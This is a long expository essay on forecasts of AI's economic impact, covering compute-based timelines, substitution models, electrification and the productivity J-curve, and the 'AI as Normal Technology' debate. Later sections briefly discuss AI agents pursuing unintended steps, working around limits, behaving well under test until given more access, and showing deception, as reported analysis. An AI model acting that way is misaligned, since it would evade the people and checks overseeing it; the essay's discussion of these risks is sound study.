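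The second step is to estimate when somebody could pay for it. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that no developer would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining the two steps, Cotra estimated about an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

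Compute is easy to measure, but the amount required for transformative AI is extremely uncertain. Cotra said that her estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by 2022 she had moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because algorithms had improved faster than she expected.

Little of her method concerns growth, either. Epoch AI's summary suggests that she would probably have used the same six estimates with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. Her date is therefore mainly a forecast of when somebody could train a model roughly as capable as a brain. To link such a model to a tenfold rise in growth, she imagined a "virtual human" that does whatever a remote worker can do, about as well, quickly and cheaply. She believed this would be enough for a transformation,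 and perhaps more than enough.

Other indicators measure economic activity more directly, such as investment in power stations and robots, or the number of people leaving jobs that AI can do. They would probably give less warning than compute but better evidence that a transformation had begun. None has been tested, because no economy is known to have sustained growth of 30% a year without copying a richer one.

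### What mental labour alone could add

A remote worker can't do physical work, so Cotra's assumption depends on how much an economy could gain from mental work alone. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It divides the economy into mental and physical work and sets mental work at 46% of the total, the share of US wages earned in jobs that people can do from home. It assumes that AI multiplies the amount of mental work by x and that the amount of physical work stays the same.

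The result depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If mental work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use σ% more of it relative to physical work. A low value means that the two are poor substitutes, as when a builder can't use a second set of drawings in place of bricks. With this measure, output compared with today's is:

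$$Y = \left(0.46\,x^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.54\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.46/x + 0.54}$$

The same arithmetic applies to a journey with 46 minutes of driving and 54 minutes of walking. A car that goes x times faster divides only the driving time by x. Even with an infinitely fast car, the journey takes 54 minutes, so a traveller could make at most 100/54, or about 1.85, journeys in the time one used to take. Similarly, unlimited mental work could raise output by at most 85%.

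At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling. The formula becomes x to the power of 0.46, and a hundredfold increase in mental work multiplies output by about 8. The last column of the table shows an elasticity of 2, at which the two kinds of work replace each other easily.

| Mental work multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
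| 10 | 1.71 | 2.88 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 8.32 | 26.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.85 | No limit | No limit |

The values in the first row are nearly the same across columns, but those in the third differ by a factor of 14. The early gains from AI may therefore be of little use in predicting where the economy will end up.

At an elasticity of 0.5, whether AI is transformative depends on how long the growth has to last. If the whole 85% gain came within two years, growth would exceed 30% a year and then fall back to its old rate. If the gain were spread over 20 years, growth would rise from 3% to about 6%, close to the economists' threshold but far below Cotra's. At an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in mental work would raise output as much as about eight years of growth at 30%.

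These figures rely on several simplifications. Wages are only part of what an economy spends on production, and the rest goes to machines, buildings and land. If labour receives 60% of all income, mental work accounts for about 28% of inputs instead of 46%, and the ceiling falls from 1.85 to 1.38. Using a single elasticity for the whole economy is also crude, because a software company can use far more extra thinking than a farm can. The most doubtful assumption is that physical work stays the same.

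### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, build a fuller model on the same idea. They wanted to explain why economists tend to predict slow change from AI while computer scientists predict explosive growth. In their view, both groups overlook that AI can expand at the speed of computing, whereas machinery and the human workforce cannot.

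Kording and Marinescu's model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording describes the intelligence sector as everything people can do virtually or remotely by processing information. The model combines inputs with the same type of formula as the calculation above, and its main result is also a ceiling. As AI expands, each addition to intelligence contributes less because the physical sector has not kept up.

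In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work, wages, jobs*, Kording gives the example of restacking a pile of books. A more intelligent person might find a faster method, but moving the books by hand still takes a minimum amount of time, so extra intelligence doesn't help once she has found the best method.

Unlike the simple calculation, the model lets workers change jobs. AI gets cheaper much faster than machinery does, so firms automate intelligence tasks first and people shift to physical jobs, which raises the limit on how much AI can increase output. In the simple calculation, if everyone in the 37% of jobs that people can do from home moved to physical work, the physical workforce would grow by 59%. Unlimited AI could then nearly triple output instead of raising it by 85%, provided the newcomers were as productive as the existing workers and had enough equipment.

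The effect on wages is less clear. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall. Extra output pushes them up, but workers crowding into physical jobs push them down. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), wages can fall only if the intelligence sector's share of employment shrinks, and even then extra output may offset the effect. That share is therefore worth watching as an early warning, although its decline would not prove that wages were about to fall.

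The ceiling follows from the assumption that the two sectors are complements, meaning that each needs the other, so the model does not prove that the real economy has a ceiling. Kording and Marinescu justify the assumption in Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* by arguing that firms replace the easiest tasks first, so each further replacement is harder than the last. That is plausible for a given set of technologies, but if AI changes the technologies themselves, tasks that were hard to replace may become easy.

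### Robots and faster research

Unlimited mental labour could change the physical sector too, because it would include unlimited engineering work to design better robots, plan the factories that build them and write the software that runs them. In the simple calculation at an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on the economy's output rises in proportion to the amount of physical work.

Research could raise output even without more robots. A better crop variety lets the same farmers with the same tractors harvest more grain. In his summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky focuses on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. If such AI made all work 30% more productive every year, the economy would grow at 30% a year without additional workers or robots. Karnofsky's argument predates Kording and Marinescu's but is the natural answer to it.

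Agrawal and colleagues, however, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who argues that experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new products limit the pace of innovation even when intelligence is unlimited. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. If experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI reduces the other half to nothing, research goes only twice as fast. AI could speed up research further by choosing experiments better or replacing some with simulations, but probably not in every field. Jones also finds that AI which can do many kinds of research task is worth more than AI which is superhuman at a few, which makes Karnofsky's brilliant but narrow scientist less likely to transform the economy.

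It also matters what the AI is researching. Research that only improves AI adds to a kind of work that is already abundant, and at an elasticity of 0.5 this does not raise the ceiling. To raise it, the research has to improve farming, building, manufacturing or robots. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* calls Davidson's conditions for automated AI research to produce explosive growth "demanding".

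The counter-argument therefore depends largely on how fast an economy can expand its physical capacity. If the number of robots and robot factories can double every two and a half years, and mines and power stations keep up, growth could eventually reach the rate in Cotra's definition. If doubling takes ten years, the economy would grow at about 7% a year, which would meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition but not Cotra's. Growth would start slowly in either case, because even Denain and Rivière's higher estimate of robot production in 2030 is tiny compared with the human workforce.

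## Electricity as a model for AI's economic effects

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used electricity as the benchmark for the middle level of their scale of transformative AI, one level below the industrial revolution. The comparison was already popular. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had spread it in early 2017 by calling AI "the new electricity". According to insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017), he argued that electricity had transformed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing, and that AI now had a clear path to transforming many industries. A year later Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called AI more profound than electricity or fire.

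Ng's claim was mainly about how many industries AI would transform. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), he says he has "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI won't transform within several years. Economists who use the comparison usually add a claim about timing. Electric motors first drove factory machines in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories. If AI follows the same course, its largest effects will come long after the technology is introduced.

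### Three criteria for a general-purpose technology

Both claims rest on the idea that electricity and AI are general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives three criteria for such technologies. Many industries must use the technology as an input, it must have the potential to keep improving, and it must make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. The electric motor met the last criterion because it let engineers design better factories as well as save energy.

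*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues, is the best-known early estimate of how widely language models could spread. The first "GPT" in the title refers to OpenAI's models and the second to general-purpose technologies. The paper counts a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks in US occupations. By these ratings, about 80% of workers had jobs with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% had jobs with at least half exposed. A model by itself could speed up about 15% of all tasks, but the share rose to between 47% and 56% with software built around the model.

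Those 2023 judgments were about what models could do, whether or not anyone used them that way. Anthropic has since matched conversations with its model Claude to lists of job tasks. In early 2025, it found that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. In January 2026, it put the share at 49%, but that figure pooled all its data up to then, so it could not have fallen. Programming's share of use was far larger than its share of jobs. AI therefore seems to meet the criterion of wide use, though unevenly, and usage data don't show how much time anyone saved.

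Electricity clearly meets the criterion of improvement. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower, and within about a decade textile mills had motors of several hundred horsepower. AI has improved quickly too. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two and a half years earlier.

There is less evidence that AI makes research in other industries more productive. Robotics is one good example of this, because developers built vision-language-action models on models trained on language and images. One would need similar examples from many industries to be confident that AI meets this criterion as electricity did.

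Researchers disagree about whether even electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia (2018) reports that Moser and Nicholas applied similar criteria to the patents of publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the hypothesis. He concludes that either no technology meets the criteria or the usual measures don't test them properly. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) also argues for methods other than counting patents. It finds that electrification raised energy productivity, the output from each unit of energy, in Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes. This is a narrower benefit than higher overall productivity.

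The criteria can also be too loose. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), the economic historians David and Wright mention proposed lists that range from the waterwheel to lasers, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2010) reports that the economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven lists and found only steam, electricity and information technology on all of them. AI may well belong on such a list, but that would be little evidence of how large its effect will be.

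### From one shaft to many motors

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* uses the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos (electrical generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electrification reached the halfway mark roughly two decades later.

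Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts the share of factory power from electric motors at about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. In the earlier steam-powered factories, he writes, one large engine turned steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working. If the engine broke down, production could stop in the whole building.

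| Arrangement | How power reached the machines | Effect on the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam with line shafts | One engine turned long shafts, with a belt to each machine | Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts |
| Electric line shafts | Electric motors turned the same long shafts | Very little |
| Group drive | Each group of machines had a motor and a short shaft | Managers could separate departments and switch them off |
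| Unit drive | Each machine had its own motor | Machines could stand in the order of the work |

At first manufacturers replaced only the steam engine. In 1895 a textile mill in Connecticut had one electric motor driving 1,200 looms through the old system of belts. Factories with group drive typically used 20% to 25% less coal than those with steam-driven shafts, but this hardly affected their total costs, because fuel accounted for only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product.

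The larger gains came from rearranging the work. With a motor on each machine, materials could move from one step to the next without doubling back. Removing the shafts and belts made room for overhead cranes, let in more light and reduced the grease and dust in the air. Operators could also control machine speeds more precisely. Engineers who discussed the change at technical meetings around 1900 often reported 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. They were enthusiasts, so their figures may be high. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

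Most manufacturers still waited. A factory with working steam engines and shafts was too valuable to scrap, and unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. The machines also had to be adapted for individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30% of their products. Buyers needed expert help too, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them free of charge. Unit drive probably did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with electricity in 1962.

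David and Wright add that the price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after about 1914, as companies built larger power stations and connected them over wider areas. High investment in the 1920s then let manufacturers build new factories designed for unit drive. These could be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

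### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919, then by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth then slowed to just under 2% a year from 1929 to 1937. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. In the exception, transport equipment, productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

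Factories also began to get more from their buildings and machines. Output per unit of capital had been falling for 40 years, but in Devine's figures it rose by about half between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that it rose most in the industries that electrified most. One would expect this pattern if electricity let manufacturers remove expensive equipment and move materials faster.

Productivity grew much less in the whole economy than in manufacturing. Total factor productivity in the private sector grew by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. That is below the 3% to 5% a year that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold for transformative AI implies. So if AI raises productivity as much as electricity did in its best decade, it will fall short of the economists' definition, and much further short of Cotra's.

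### How much was due to electricity

David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of electrified factories and changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during World War I, and Congress then restricted it by law. Partly as a result, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited electrified factories because a single careless worker could disrupt a fast production line. More young Americans were also finishing high school.

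*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell. This is good evidence that electricity helped the companies that adopted it, but it doesn't settle whether electricity caused the national surge, because many other things changed in the same years.

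Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) conclude in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* that electricity gave no generalized boost to productivity. They measured electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and separated long-term trends in output per worker from cycles of boom and slump. In the United States, the trend improved from about 1909, and the permanent gains came mostly before 1924. They judged that much of the rapid growth of the 1920s was an ordinary boom. The European countries adopted electricity along similar paths, but Britain's gains came mainly in the 1930s and France's in the 1920s, while Germany had no lasting acceleration.

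Germany is a weak counterexample, because war and its aftermath damaged the economy so badly that they could have hidden any benefit from electricity. But the differences among the other countries suggest that a technology's spread is a poor predictor of when productivity will rise.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated American productivity for 38 sectors between 1899 and 1941. They put total factor productivity growth at 1.3% a year, below the older standard estimate of 1.7%, partly because they attributed more growth to improvements in the workforce's education. Electricity and the other "great inventions" of the period accounted for just under 40% of total factor productivity growth, and unglamorous sectors such as construction, farming and food sometimes contributed a lot. They also rejected the idea that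 electricity drove growth indirectly through benefits that spread to other sectors. They gave more credit to the American economy's ability to replace old businesses and methods with new ones.

These criticisms weaken David's account of national growth more than his account of how factories changed. The engineers Devine cites described the rebuilding at the time, and the North Carolina evidence suggests it was worthwhile. The economy-wide surge probably had several causes, and how much electricity contributed is uncertain.

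### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding a factory can also make productivity statistics misleading, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they write that realizing the potential of a general-purpose technology takes "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments". Intangible investments include training, new procedures and redesigned jobs. Like machines, they cost money and pay off over years, but statisticians mostly don't count them as part of what an economy produces.

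Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. It buys an AI system and takes ten workers off production for a year to reorganize the records, train colleagues and write new procedures. In the second year, five workers continue this work. In the third year, everyone is back in production, and the new methods let them make 112 units. In the table, the value of the reorganization is the number of goods the company gave up to do it.

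| Year | Goods made | Value of reorganization | Measured productivity | Productivity with reorganization counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 112 | 0 | 112 | 109 |

In the first year, 90 of the company's 100 people make 90 units, while the other ten develop a better way to run the company. Statisticians count only the units, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. If they also counted the ten people's work as output, they would find no fall.

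In the third year, measured productivity is too high rather than too low. The company now benefits from 15 units' worth of past reorganization, as it would from a machine that had cost 15 units. If interest and wear on such an asset come to 20% of its value a year, using it costs 3 units. The company therefore makes 112 units with inputs worth 103, so its productivity is about 109% of the original level. Statisticians who leave out the asset get 112%, and they record an 18% rise from the second year to the third when the full figure is 9%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then overshoots, roughly in the shape of a J.

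Weak productivity figures soon after a technology arrives are therefore poor evidence about whether it works. If the company's reorganization had failed and left it making 100 units in the third year, its figures for the first two years would have been the same. Someone who expects AI to have a huge effect can always explain disappointing statistics as the bottom of the curve, so that explanation needs separate evidence, such as surveys of what companies spend on reorganization and whether their later output justifies the spending.

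The historical evidence for a dip is not strong either. Ristuccia and Solomou found no long slowdown in any country they studied that they could attribute to the early spread of electricity. That doesn't refute the J-curve, because the dip may be too small to see. If companies spend 1% of an economy's output on reorganizing, measured output is only about 1% too low, and an ordinary recession would hide that. American productivity has also shown no obvious dip since mid-2022, but AI investment was small for part of that period, so the figures are weak evidence for or against a J-curve.

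### Where AI differs from electricity

Most factories could not buy electricity until new power stations and wires had been built. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. AI reaches users through existing computers and networks, so a company can start using a new model on the day of its release. This should considerably shorten the delay before AI affects the economy, although AI companies need new data centres to serve many more users.

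The need to build power lines only partly explains why factories were slow to reorganize around electricity. In 1909, nearly two thirds of the electric motor capacity in American factories ran on power that the factories generated themselves. These factories already had electricity, but most still arranged their machines around drive shafts. Similarly, a hospital can buy access to a language model in an afternoon and then take years to decide who may use it and for which tasks.

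The second delay can be shorter for newcomers. In Japan, many small weaving workshops had never had steam engines and went straight from hand looms to electric ones. David and Wright report that by 1930 Japan had switched to electric power more completely than the United States, using borrowed technology. A company founded today around AI has a similar advantage because it has no old procedures to replace. If such companies take customers from older ones quickly, AI could spread through the economy faster than existing companies reorganize.

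Electric motors also replaced something cheap. Devine estimated that driving machinery, including the engines and their upkeep, certainly made up less than 10% of a product's total cost and probably closer to 5%. Halving a 5% cost would have saved about 2.5%, so a manufacturer who did not plan to rearrange the factory had little reason to switch quickly. Mental work is a much larger expense, at about 28% of an economy's costs on the earlier illustrative figures. Halving that would save 14% even if nobody reorganized anything.

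This seems to be the most important economic difference between the two technologies. It gives companies a reason to adopt AI before they work out how to reorganize, and it means AI's direct effect could be large. But the saving depends on AI doing whole pieces of work. If AI drafts a report in seconds but a person still needs as long as before to check it, the company may save almost nothing unless it changes who checks what.

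AI might also do some of the reorganizing. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI system can itself write procedures, convert old records and train staff, which are among the costs that cause the dip in the J-curve. But electrification took more than planning, and owners also delayed it by refusing to scrap equipment that still worked. With AI, managers still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and staff, customers and regulators may have to agree, although better plans make these decisions easier.

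AI may also affect workers differently from electricity. Electricity took over physical work, and the new factories needed people who could read, calculate and learn new routines. In North Carolina, electrification raised average wages even as labour's share fell. If AI takes over much of the mental work, people may not be able to move into better-paid mental jobs as they did then. Electricity also eliminated jobs, and new ones appeared that nobody had predicted, but people were still better than any machine at thinking. That history is therefore limited evidence about a technology that competes with people at mental work.

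Another difference is that AI can help invent its successor. Developers already use AI models to write the software for new ones. Electricity did this on a smaller scale, for instance by powering the machine tools that made better motors and generators, but human engineers still had to come up with the ideas. If AI did most of the research, it might improve much faster than electrical technology did, and the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for might keep growing. As Jones argues, experiments and approvals would still take time. Faster invention also might not speed up adoption, because a company may put off a costly reorganization if it expects a much better system next year.

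### What the comparison can predict

The history of electricity supports the prediction that AI's full effect on productivity will come after its invention, and that much of it will depend on how companies reorganize. The history of personal computers also supports this. According to David and Wright, companies in the 1980s used them for whatever was easiest to introduce, such as better-looking documents and more detailed reports, and often connected them to old mainframes as simple terminals. This improved some services but did little to change how people worked together. They compare it to group drive, in which factories added motors without removing the shafts. A company is probably at a similar stage with AI if its office workers use chatbots to write the same reports faster, but the same managers still approve them at the same weekly meeting.

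Not every major technology requires such changes. Manufacturers who replaced water wheels with steam engines kept the same shafts and belts and did not have to redesign their factories much. An AI that could do everything a remote worker does, as Cotra imagined, might likewise fit into existing jobs with little disruption, attending meetings and answering emails as a new employee would. Companies might gain more by redesigning the work around it, but they could benefit before doing so.

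The length of the delay is much harder to predict. David and Wright thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but they warned against using it to predict that a surge must follow, or when. How a technology spreads depends on future business decisions, public policy and expectations. AI therefore won't necessarily take the roughly 36 years that passed between the first electric motor in a factory and motors supplying half the power. A shorter delay seems more likely, perhaps much shorter, because AI can use existing networks and offers larger direct savings.

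The history of electrification does not provide a reliable figure for the size of AI's effect on growth, because economists disagree about how much growth electrification caused, even when they study the same decades. A better estimate would have to start from what AI can do, what that work costs today and how easily the rest of the economy can expand.

The comparison is least useful for judging whether people could lose control of AI. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can choose ones that its operator never intended. Engineers made electricity safer with insulation, fuses and building codes, and standards and limits on what AI systems may do will probably help too. But a capable AI system might notice a limit that stood between it and its goal and look for a way around it, which an electric current cannot do with a fuse.

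Ng dismissed this danger in 2017, comparing worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no clear path to sentient AI. The electricity comparison doesn't support that argument, which is doubtful anyway because a system doesn't need to be sentient to take an action that nobody wanted.

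## AI as a normal technology, and the replies

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the history of electricity to argue about AI's dangers as well as its economic effects. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as a kind of separate species that may soon become superintelligent and escape human control. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

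Two weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two texts as rivals ever since.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Language models led to code editors with AI built in, which some people now use to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage, adaptation, might involve extreme personalisation.

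Obstacles slow progress at every stage. Building a reliable product takes longer when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took two decades because developers could not safely deploy unreliable software widely. Much of what companies know is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn how people do the work separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

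Adoption also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that workers produce 25% more per hour when they use AI. Using the models of 2024 for every working hour would therefore have produced a one-time productivity gain of 25%.

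Adaptation is slowest where mistakes can endanger people's health or freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

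They also see limits on invention, such as researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, but their conclusion doesn't depend on these. Even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, products and institutions would hold back the effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI, not benchmark scores, can test the economic part of their view.

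### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change one's environment. A model might keep a company's accounts perfectly, but it can't pay anyone until somebody gives it access to the bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AI risk often confuse the two. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for instance, includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, as well as ordering materials and directing experiments, which are powers that people would have to grant.

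Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capability to keep rising, so they would control it by limiting its power. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. They oppose requiring a person to approve every decision, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They also predict that a growing share of human work will be telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers now oversee machines.

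Firms have their own reasons to keep this control. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. This argument works well for systems that make obvious mistakes, but less well for one that recognises a test and behaves well until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Nobody knows whether detection will keep ahead of deception, though much of their confidence about control depends on it doing so.

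### Resilience instead of restriction

Some policies that would help against a superintelligence could make ordinary harms worse. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI lets governments watch them closely, but it also gives those companies more power, and a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit others, so they want it to be widely available. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for building powerful models, export controls on hardware and bans on models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce such rules ever more harshly.

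Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Because a model cannot detect whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, they would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training. They recommend protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, requiring reports of incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also recommend more competition, including open models, but accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advise governments to promote competition cautiously and be ready to change course.

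One could support most of this programme without accepting that AI is a normal technology. The thesis matters mainly for the choice between open models and restrictions on who may build them. According to a legal review at Jotwell, the argument does not extend to laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In April 2025 some prominent commentators said that OpenAI's new model o3 was a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the next month in *AGI is not a milestone* that it would not matter much even if this were true. They argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its use had immediate consequences. On the day a system meets some definition of AGI, by contrast, firms still have to build products, train staff and change procedures, and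 the system gains no power that people have not given it. Businesses and governments would therefore have no reason to change their plans if a company declared that it had built AGI.

To show how little meeting a definition of AGI might establish, they imagine a more competent version of o3 that can find any web page and run any code it finds. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn from experience or work reliably in an office.

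Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each common kind of definition. Developers can raise scores on a set of tests without making a system more useful, and nobody can easily observe whether a system understands the world as people do. They are more sympathetic to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work would obviously matter. But they think it is a category error to test for that property in a laboratory, since it also depends on how people use the system. Even a very capable AI can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run experiments on patients.

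The medical example is weak evidence about ability, because a ban on such experiments would limit what the AI is allowed to do, not what it is able to do. This is why Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that nobody can be sure a system has the ability until people have tried it in real workplaces.

People can also make AGI a milestone by agreement. Before April 2026, a verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have immediately ended some of its payments to Microsoft, even if nothing had changed in offices or hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that self-improving AI might have sudden effects, so they want early warning of it. They point out that definitions of AGI would not provide this, because AGI and self-improving AI could each arrive without the other.

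### The reply from the AI 2027 authors

Scott Alexander wrote the main response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital's medical director needs long hours of meetings before buying a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without telling the hospital. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He thinks language models fit easily into existing work because people can consult them much as they would a colleague.

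Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that access to a technology is not the same as diffusion. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These figures are better evidence of diffusion than a count of everyone who has tried AI, though they describe the use of models that are now old.

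Alexander also disputes the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he argues that the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how much data AI needs, and that need could shrink. The comparison understates how much learning teenagers need, because they have spent 16 years seeing how things move before their first lesson. Still, he is right that the two decades are not a fixed limit, although the length of a drug trial is harder to reduce.

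His central objection is that AI could transform the world without first spreading through the economy. AI laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they could automate their own research quickly. The resulting systems might then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to simplify regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

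The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero, and they contrast it with nuclear war. Alexander replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. He compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who dismissed Covid in early March 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. His objection seems right, since not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero. It is a weaker objection to the policies they propose, because stronger cybersecurity and better monitoring would also help against misaligned AI.

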